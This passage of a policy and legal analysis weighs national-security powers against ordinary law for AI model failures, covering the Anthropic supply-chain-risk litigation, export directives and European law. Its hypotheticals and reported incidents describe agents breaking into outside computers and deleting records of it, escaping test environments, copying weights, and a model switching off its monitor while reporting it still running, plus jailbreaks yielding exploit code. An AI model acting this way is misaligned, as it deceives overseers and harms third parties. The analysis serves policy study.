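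Legion LegalTech would have faced the same test in its suit over the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive. Commerce's reading of the law was weak, but that alone might not have made the directive a clear violation. Legion's best argument would probably have been that Commerce skipped the public comment process in section 4817, because Congress wrote that requirement into the export statute itself.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, but section 552(b) of Title 5 exempts properly classified records, trade secrets and anything that certain other laws protect. One of those laws, section 4820(h) of Title 50, covers information that Commerce obtains for export control. Another, section 3605 of the same title, protects information about the NSA's activities even if it isn't classified. A request to the NSA for its hacking threshold would therefore almost certainly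 fail. A request to the Treasury for the administrative parts of the unpublished framework might do better, since Treasury officials would have to justify withholding them under another exemption.

### Deference, and evidence a company can't see

Judges defer to officials on many technical questions and even more on national security, partly because they lack access to the government's intelligence and partly because a mistake could lead to deaths. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training, even for peaceful purposes. It accepted the government's prediction that such help would free the groups' resources for violence. But it also wrote that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role", so both the government and its challengers can cite the decision.

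Courts defer most to officials' predictions, such as whether a foreign army will get hold of a jailbroken model. A judge can more easily check whether an official followed the steps that Congress required.

The government can also keep evidence from the other side or, under the state secrets privilege, remove it from the case entirely. The Supreme Court established the privilege in a 1953 case, after the Air Force refused to give three widows its report on a bomber crash. The report became public decades later. It described poor maintenance and, by most accounts, contained no important secrets.

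Companies have some protection. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The court held that Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. On 18 August 2026 the court applied similar requirements to the Pentagon's listing of Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, as a "Chinese military company". The government can postpone these steps if it shows that it must act urgently, for example because a suspected terrorist group might move its money.

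### How Anthropic became a supply-chain risk

The leading case on these doctrines for AI developers did not arise from a model failure. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company had a top-secret facility clearance and, from July 2025, a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

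In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target by itself. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. Defence officials objected that a supplier was constraining the military more than the law did.

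On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth ordered the designation. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, an order that the government later conceded had no statutory basis.

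The Pentagon used two statutes, both written to keep dangerous technology out of government systems. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either. They differ in ways that proved important:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
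| What the Pentagon can restrict | Supplies for its national security systems | Its information-technology contracts and subcontracts |
| Where the company can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful (27 August) | Upheld (25 September) |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. In its four-page risk memo, the Pentagon had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government said it would have reached the same decision even if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because officials had accepted stricter terms for two years without calling them a security risk.

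The memo also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. By the summer the government no longer defended this claim. Anthropic supplies a copy of the model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. After that, Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's requests, change the model or switch it off. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, and that many other software suppliers pose the same risk.

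Following the Hesai decision, Judge Lin held that Anthropic should have received notice before the designation, and she saw no urgency that would justify omitting it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Michael had been negotiating the contract and had also written the memo, though the Pentagon's own rules required the risk assessment to come from its intelligence office.

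The ruling doesn't make the Pentagon buy Claude. Lin also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers.

Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, takes the opposing view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that the words "national security" can't end judicial review, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that commanders face when the supplier of a vital system reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander who plans an operation around Claude needs to know beforehand whether it will do the work.

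The government also argued that the California decision had no bearing on the second designation because the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

### The appeals ruling

The D.C. Circuit had already shown some caution about interfering when it refused, on 8 April, to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court comparing financial harm to "a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

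On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began with the influence a developer has over its own model. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and to follow a written set of principles. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would perform as needed.

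The majority then had to fit this concern into the statute. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" implies bad intent because it appears in a list that begins with sabotage. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that filed a brief for Anthropic, the majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The judges read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow it.

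The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, regardless of what the company had said about AI policy. The statute lets an agency act before giving notice if the need is urgent, and the majority found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterwards. Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, reported that the Pentagon had upheld its decision in June despite Anthropic's response.

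Lin and the majority drew different conclusions from a similar history. Lin described refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also noted that Anthropic had told the Pentagon it had no objection to the overseas use. The majority put more weight on the Pentagon's remaining uncertainty and said national security judgments called for "more deference".

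Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent focused on the statute. She concluded that Congress was worried about "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that the majority's definition makes a supply-chain risk of any contractor able and willing to enforce terms that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

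On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the three judges or by the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's records pointed to a narrower purpose. On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive. For now, the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force.

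### Could the same reasoning cover a model failure?

Both sides agree that Anthropic meant to restrict how the Pentagon used Claude. The majority's reasoning could still apply to an accident, because it doesn't depend on the developer's motives. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those descriptions fit every frontier model, and the government conceded in California that Claude's technology was no riskier than that of other frontier models.

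A jailbreak would fit the statute most easily, because "any person" includes an outsider who tricks a military model into revealing data or refusing orders. Such an attacker would be hostile, so even Henderson's narrower reading might let the Pentagon exclude a model with a serious jailbreak that has not been fixed.

Misaligned conduct is harder to fit, because a model is not a person. The government could argue that the developer "manipulates" the model's operation by training it, and that the majority's definition requires no bad intent. The developer would answer that nobody skilfully arranges behaviour that surprises everyone. If the model had interfered with a weapons system, a court as deferential as the majority might well accept the government's argument. The Pentagon would also have to determine that no less intrusive measure, such as limiting the model's network access, was reasonably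 available.

### Europe and Britain

An EU member state can't set aside EU law simply by saying that a measure protects national security. The Court of Justice ruled this way on 6 October 2020 in *Privacy International*, a case about a British law that made telephone companies hand over customers' data in bulk to the security agencies. Britain relied on the treaty clause that leaves national security to the member states. The Court distinguished what a state's agencies do themselves from what the state orders companies to do. EU privacy law applied to the companies, so it limited what Britain could order.

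In *La Quadrature du Net*, decided the same day, the Court let governments order companies to keep everyone's communications data during a serious threat to national security. The threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must be temporary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it.

Suppose Germany ordered a developer to cut off foreign users of a jailbroken model. The developer could argue that the order restricted trade within the EU more than security required, and a German court could refer that question to the Court of Justice. Germany would have a stronger position if the developer relied only on the AI Act, because the Act has a national security exemption. The exemption might even cover a company acting for the state, though the Court has not yet interpreted it.

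British courts can use secret evidence without showing it to the company concerned. Under section 6 of the Justice and Security Act 2013, a judge can allow closed hearings in a civil case that exclude the company and its lawyers. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, argues for the company in those hearings. After reading the secret material, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with the company without permission. The company may therefore lose without learning why, but the judge still hears the evidence tested, whereas the American state secrets privilege removes it from the case altogether.

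### One failure, two tracks

In a hypothetical case, an American developer's AI agent orders supplies for hospitals at home and abroad, and for a Pentagon contractor. One weekend, copies of the agent break into a trucking company's computers to speed up their deliveries, then delete the records of what they did. Nobody is hurt, and the developer discovers the break-in on Monday.

On the market track, California's attorney general could sue over the developer's assurances that its agents were safe. On the security track, Commerce could send an is-informed letter, or the Pentagon could exclude the model from its supply chain. Both departments would have to stretch their statutes somewhat, but the comparison assumes that they try.

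| | California lawsuit | Export letter | Pentagon exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks for an emergency order, often years for a final one | The same day | Immediate if the secretary finds urgency |
| Publicity | Complaint and most hearings are public | Private unless someone releases the letter | The developer must be told, but the public need not be |
| Notice | Normally before a judge orders anything | The letter itself | Before the decision, unless it is urgent |
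| Court review | Both sides see the evidence, and the loser can appeal | Mainly constitutional claims and clear excess of power | The D.C. Circuit, which may read classified evidence privately |
| Who is bound | The developer | The developer, in its dealings with foreigners | The Pentagon and its contractors |

Commerce restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, whereas California took nearly four months to sue OpenAI after the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Commerce's speed would make the security track look much more useful if the agents were still breaking into computers on Monday afternoon.

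But neither security measure would necessarily stop them. American hospitals could keep using the agent after an export letter, and everyone outside the military supply chain could keep using it after a Pentagon exclusion. The developer could keep running it internally in both cases. A California judge could order the developer to suspend the agent until it had fixed the containment and monitoring, though that order might come after the damage was done.

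Once California filed a public complaint, other hospitals would also know to check their agents' records, and the haulage company could learn who had broken in. A private letter to the developer would not alert either of them. If the agents had used an unpatched software flaw, publishing the details could help criminals, but a judge can seal those details and leave the rest of the case open. Neither track would bind a rival developer whose agent had the same fault.

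## Arguments over where the line should fall

Participants in the debate have offered at least five criteria that an official could use to choose between the two tracks for the hospital-supply agent: the severity of the harm, the model's capability, a hostile state's involvement, the difficulty of undoing the damage, and whether markets or insurers could price the risk. Each seems sensible on its own, but they lead to different choices in fairly ordinary cases.

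### Five criteria and three cases

Suppose a user jailbreaks a commercial model and gets it to write code that exploits an unpatched flaw in widely used software. In a second case, an agent escapes from a test environment and breaks into a company's server, and the company spends a week cleaning up. In a third, a model switches off a monitor and reports that the monitor is still running. The developer finds out a month later, and nothing else has gone wrong.

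The table shows which kind of measure each criterion favours.

| Criterion | Jailbreak that yields exploit code | Escape with little damage | Model that deceives its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm so far | Market | Market | Market |
| Capability | Security, if the model is an excellent hacker | Same | Same, but the model may hide its skill |
| Hostile state | Security, if a state could use the code | Market | Market |
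| Irreversibility | Depends how fast users repair the flaw | Market, unless the agent copied its weights | Market, unless the model has helped train another |
| No workable price | Security | Market | Security |

If officials judged only by the harm already done, they would leave all three cases to the market, along with nearly every other failure until the first catastrophe. They therefore have to estimate possible harm, which is much harder. A one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as 100 certain deaths. If the true chance is one in 10 million, the expected toll is a tenth of a death, and nobody can say with confidence which figure is closer for a particular model.

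Governments consider more than the number of deaths when they respond to a harm. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical country whose coal power station kills ten of its neighbour's citizens a year through air pollution. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the power station, but it could realistically bomb the launch site if the same country fired a missile that killed five people.

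A capability criterion classifies the model and ignores the incident, so it treats all three cases the same way if they involve the same model. Its main advantage is that officials can apply it before anything has happened. But it would put models that have never failed under security powers, and if hacking skill keeps coming with general ability, it may soon cover every frontier model. In the jailbreak case, it would make more sense to ask what the code adds to what attackers already have, as Anthropic did with the Fable 5 exploit.

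The Commerce Department based its restriction of Fable 5 on the involvement of hostile states. This criterion is hard to apply because a foreign intelligence service could probably use almost any serious jailbreak, but proof that it had done so would usually come too late. The criterion leaves the escaped agent to the market, because the agent belongs to an American company and is not under foreign control. The deceptive model would count as a national security matter if a foreign government had planted the behaviour by tampering with the training data, but the developer might need weeks to find that out.

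A small incident can matter a great deal if its effects can't be reversed. A developer can repair its filters after a jailbreak, but it can't recall exploit code the model has already given out. An escaped agent does little lasting harm if engineers can shut it down, but it may do a lot if it has copied its weights somewhere they can't find. Anthropic (2026) combines several of these ideas in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal for federal law that selects risks whose harm would be severe, hard to reverse, and plausible with near-term models.

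The last criterion comes from economics. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) describes misuse and misalignment as possible security externalities, meaning harms to people other than the buyer and seller. Businesses and governments tend to be cautious customers, but consumers often can't judge a model's safety, and a model that a company uses only internally has no customers.

Insurance could correct some of this, but an insurer needs a record of past claims and policyholders who don't all claim at once. A week's clean-up after a break-in is fairly easy to insure, but exploit code for popular software could hit thousands of policyholders on the same day. A deceptive model may cause no claims for years while it falsifies the records the insurer uses to set the premium.

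A risk that nobody can price isn't automatically a security matter. Private insurers could not cover the worst possible accident at a nuclear power station, so in 1957 Congress capped the operators' liability and had the government pay part of the cost. A civilian agency still licenses American reactors, largely in public.

The criteria conflict most over the jailbreak and the escape. Someone worried mainly about hostile states will restrict the jailbroken model and leave the escape to ordinary law, even though only the escaped agent broke into anything. American policy in the summer of 2026 roughly followed this pattern. Someone worried mainly about irreversible harm could reasonably do the opposite, because users can fix the software flaw, while the next agent to escape might take its weights with it.

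### How an issue becomes a security matter

All five criteria assume that something about the failure itself determines whether it is a national security matter. Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, holds instead that an issue becomes a security matter when an audience accepts it as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures.

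Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains how an issue becomes a security matter. Someone with authority, usually a minister or another powerful figure, declares a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as the state, the economy or a way of life. Like saying "I do" at a wedding, the declaration changes the situation as well as describing it. But it succeeds only if the relevant audience agrees, whether that is the public, legislators or other officials. Terrorism has led governments to suspend civil rights and go to war, while road accidents, which kill far more people, have not.

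The Fable 5 directive fits part of this account. Commerce Secretary Lutnick named a threat, foreign military intelligence, and took an unusual measure against it. Many cybersecurity experts objected, and he withdrew the measure within three weeks, so one could call it a failed attempt at securitisation. But Lutnick did not need to persuade anyone before acting, because he claimed powers that Congress had already granted. The theory's emphasis on persuasion explains less when the law already provides emergency powers.

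In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) accept that officials can also securitise an issue by handling it as a threat in practice. They analysed 25 American texts and statements about AI from government bodies, technical experts and the press, and found two ways of talking about danger. Threat language identifies an enemy, stresses urgency and supports exceptional measures. Risk language concerns the causes of possible harm and supports precaution, often through ordinary regulation.

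One study compared President Biden's 2023 executive order with a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president. Passages about regulation made up 20 per cent of the coded material in the order and 3 per cent in the report, while passages about militarisation made up under 2 per cent of the order and nearly 11 per cent of the report. The sample was small, at 25 hand-picked texts, and a national security commission can be expected to focus on national security. Still, the comparison supports the idea that the office a government puts in charge may influence whether the government sees an enemy or a hazard. Executive Order 14409 put the NSA in charge of the threshold.

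Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also distinguish protecting a nation from protecting humanity. The two aims can coincide. If the United States made developers guard their model weights against Chinese spies, that would also keep the weights from criminals everywhere. But a government that mainly wants to beat a rival may take less care, and in the extreme case might attack the rival's data centres. They conclude that governments should manage AI as a risk and, over time, move it into ordinary politics. Both work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the study, so they are unlikely to think the dangers trivial.

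The theory also doesn't show that a threat is imaginary. Some of its critics argue that climate change is so dangerous that governments ought to securitise it, and one could say the same of AI. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) finds that the United States, the EU and China all talk about safety, risk and accountability but regulate AI in very different ways, which is a reason to be cautious about what an international statement of principles, such as Britain's proposed compact, would achieve by itself.

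### The case for security treatment

Speed is the most obvious advantage of treating a model's failure as a national security matter. Criminals may use exploit code within hours, long before a regulator can publish a draft rule or a prosecutor can prepare a case. But a government can act quickly without giving up court review. One option in Anthropic's framework would let an agency facing an imminent catastrophe issue an order at once, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

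Security agencies also know things that nobody else does. OpenAI made this argument in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, citing the government's classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, accepts that these assets are real. But using them to evaluate models would require security clearances and data-sharing arrangements that do not exist in usable form. The government also lacks the developers' staff, their latest methods and guaranteed access to their models, so an intelligence agency working alone would understand the attackers better than the model.

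The argument about foreign adversaries is harder to answer. In *Locked Down*, an essay on AI policy, Anton Leicht writes that security officials will ask developers whether someone will find a jailbreak, and whether a rival could copy the model by sending it enough questions. The company can honestly answer only that there probably won't be many jailbreaks, or that copying would take time. Leicht thinks no intelligence official will be satisfied with these answers, and that the officials will have a point. He expects security controls to keep growing whether or not anyone likes them.

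This argument applies best to theft and misuse, and only weakly to an agent that attacks its own country's computers. The CNAS paper acknowledges that the wish to stay ahead of China can lead developers to neglect misuse and misalignment, so pursuing one security interest may harm another.

Finally, some harms may be too large for liability to address. A court can take only what a company has. If a developer worth $500 billion contributed to an epidemic that did $5 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a tenth of the damage. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore give the developer too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, and compensation would not help the people killed by the epidemic.

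That is a good reason to check a model before release, but civilian agencies already check new medicines and aircraft in advance. It doesn't particularly support secrecy or using an export law. Although CNAS specialises in national security, its paper mostly recommends market tools: clearer liability, support for insurance, more disclosure, and careful government purchasing. It also recommends that companies report severe misuse and misalignment risks to the government, especially those from internal models.

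### The case against it

Leicht argues that secrecy tends to reinforce itself, because once officials classify what they know, intelligence agencies can claim that only they are competent to judge a model, and outsiders can't show otherwise. The complaints about the unpublished White House framework are an early example. He also points out that METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, and that many people would have been less comfortable if an underequipped intelligence agency had done it instead. Publishing an attack method does help attackers, which is the usual objection to openness, but METR published a detailed account of the attack without giving instructions for carrying it out.

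Security treatment may also favour large incumbents. Khan observes that OpenAI's blueprint moves AI policy away from consumer protection and towards national security, where the biggest developers are indispensable partners of the state, not just companies it regulates. Compulsory audits and tests would also be a costly barrier for a start-up about to build its first frontier model. OpenAI says it wants to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups, but Khan notes that the blueprint does not specify the threshold or who would pay.

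This objection applies to ordinary regulation too, and a high enough threshold partly addresses it. Anthropic's proposed duties would cover only companies whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and that have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. A threshold can't do much about favouritism inside a secret process, though, because rivals may never learn what the favoured company received.

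Ole Wæver warned in 1993 that states may use the security label to expand their own power. The argument that Washington has created a de facto licensing system partly reflects a concern about this kind of misuse. A defender of security powers could fairly reply that politicians can misuse market regulators too, and the head of the FTC also has a role in the president's AI task force. But a company that thinks the FTC is persecuting it can usually see the evidence and argue before a judge.

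A security agency will also leave some harms unaddressed. OpenAI's blueprint defines safety as protection against cyber and weapons threats, loss of control, and AI that speeds up its own development. Khan points out that this leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which account for most existing AI regulation and much of its cost to companies. She calls the narrow definition defensible, because it covers the catastrophic risks, but also convenient for OpenAI.

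A narrow security law can coexist with other laws that deal with everyday harms. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would leave child safety and consumer protection to the states. The main danger is that Congress might override state laws broadly and replace only the provisions on catastrophes.

### Would ordinary cybersecurity be enough?

Some security experts reject the idea that escaping agents call for exceptional measures. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collects the views of four. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne thinks people are using cybersecurity as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, recommends familiar methods, such as monitoring agents, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual activity. Both men now work for companies that do business in cybersecurity, so they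 have some interest in concluding that such methods work, though they may still be right.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei did not explain how the attack would work, how the agents would persist or how they would evade the police.

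A former Anthropic employee said that nobody could unplug a frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, formerly of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, answered that the best models run only on extremely expensive machines in data centres, so there is "zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable ones running in the wild.

Tait is right that a frontier model can't hide on a home laptop, but "zero" seems too strong. Cloud companies rent out suitable machines, and OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster in July. A copy in a data centre would be easier to find and switch off than thousands of copies on home computers, but someone would have to notice it first, and OpenAI took days to notice its agents.

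The experts' practical advice is sound, and the fact that OpenAI left the monitor off in July supports it. But the advice is enough only if companies follow it. Johnson reports that security professionals also complained about the lack of federal oversight and truly independent review.

Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies reaches a similar conclusion from a more hawkish position. In *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (The National Interest, 2026), she points out that people at OpenAI weakened the safeguards, designed the test environment and gave the agents a tool that let them reach the internet. She calls these decisions reviewable and preventable. Siskind studies America's adversaries and wants stronger federal oversight, but her argument resembles the one a lawyer would make for a customer injured by a badly designed product.

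### Security as an argument against regulation

Treating AI as a national security matter has so far meant more government control, but it can also mean less. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He summarises this belief as "win first, tidy up later".

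Abiri shows that companies and politicians have both cited national security or competition with China when opposing AI regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without European-style regulation. Abiri finds a similar tendency in China, where regulators dropped a plan for blanket licensing of generative AI in 2023 but kept security assessments and strict content rules.

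Abiri argues that sacrificing regulation to win the AI race rests on three false promises. The first is a lasting American lead, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. The second is faster innovation, but clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. The third is a safer country, but Abiri thinks that racing without rules would spread tools for disinformation and biological weapons, and eventually lead companies to deploy systems that nobody can control.

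The argument about a lasting lead is persuasive but incomplete. A lead of a few months is not worth permanently weaker safety rules, though it can still help defenders. Leicht also suggests that a government that controls advanced chips and the best models could use them to keep its lead. Much of the research Abiri cites on innovation concerns environmental rules, and findings about a factory with ten years to cut its emissions may not apply well to a developer that releases a model every few months.

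Abiri's point about safety matters most for deciding where the line should fall. If an unregulated developer can lose control of a model that then attacks American computers, a rule that prevents this is itself a security policy. Some rules may not be worth the delay, but an official who opposes one on security grounds should have to explain how the country will be safer without it.

The largest companies have changed their position somewhat since the examples Abiri gives. By June 2026, OpenAI was asking for mandatory testing before release, and Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model.

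### A public power to block a release

Anthropic published its framework on 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department restricted the company's models. Under it, developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and AI that automates research in ways that worsen the other three. They would publish the results, and an independent evaluator would publish a review.

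The framework offers several options for enforcement. In one, an agency could act only if it found one of four violations:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified;
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

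The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. It might have to ask a court for any of these, and it would have to treat equally capable models alike.

Under these rules, an agency could not use its own secret assessment to block a model. This would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but if the NSA learned that a foreign army had found a dangerous jailbreak, it might have to wait for an evaluator to confirm the danger before acting. Congress could allow short-term emergency orders for such cases.

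The framework handles the three cases unevenly. The exploit code would justify a block only if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe, which seems unlikely for a jailbreak like the one in June. If an escaped agent copied its weights, the developer would have to report it even if nobody was hurt, which is stricter than California's SB 53. The framework's clauses on deception and other losses of control closely follow California's. Anthropic wrote the framework before the July attack, and a definition of loss of control that requires a death or injury now looks too narrow.

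Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) anticipated criticism that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening predictions as marketing. Anthropic also has good reason to want equal treatment and quick access to a judge, given its history with the administration. We can't judge from either motive whether the rules would work.

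OpenAI's blueprint is weaker on the most important point, whether the government can stop a release. The Commerce Department's testing centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block one, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. An understaffed centre would therefore do little more than delay releases. Khan also warns Congress against overriding state laws before the federal tests exist, because there might then be no working rules for some time. She suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

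Another compromise is to publish the threshold but keep the test secret, as exam boards do when they publish the syllabus and pass mark but not the questions. A government could announce that a model counts as dangerous if it can take over a well-defended network without human help, and state the consequences, while the NSA kept the test networks and attack methods secret. OpenAI already publishes a threshold of this kind for its own models. This arrangement would suit dangerous capabilities, but a model's escape or deception would still need a separate duty to report.

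Leicht proposes spreading authority among intelligence agencies, civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators. He suggests a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can demand evidence but can't regulate airlines. An AI version could have investigated the Hugging Face attack without waiting for OpenAI to invite it, and without anyone first deciding whether the attack was a security matter.

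He also supports the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House on 23 July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill takes its material from the broader Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

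Leicht would rather have an imperfect law soon than a better one later, because Congress tends to give the executive more power when it legislates in a crisis. His example is the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the September 11 attacks. Passing a law quickly also has a drawback if it overrides the states before federal testing is ready. Delay currently looks more likely, because Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.
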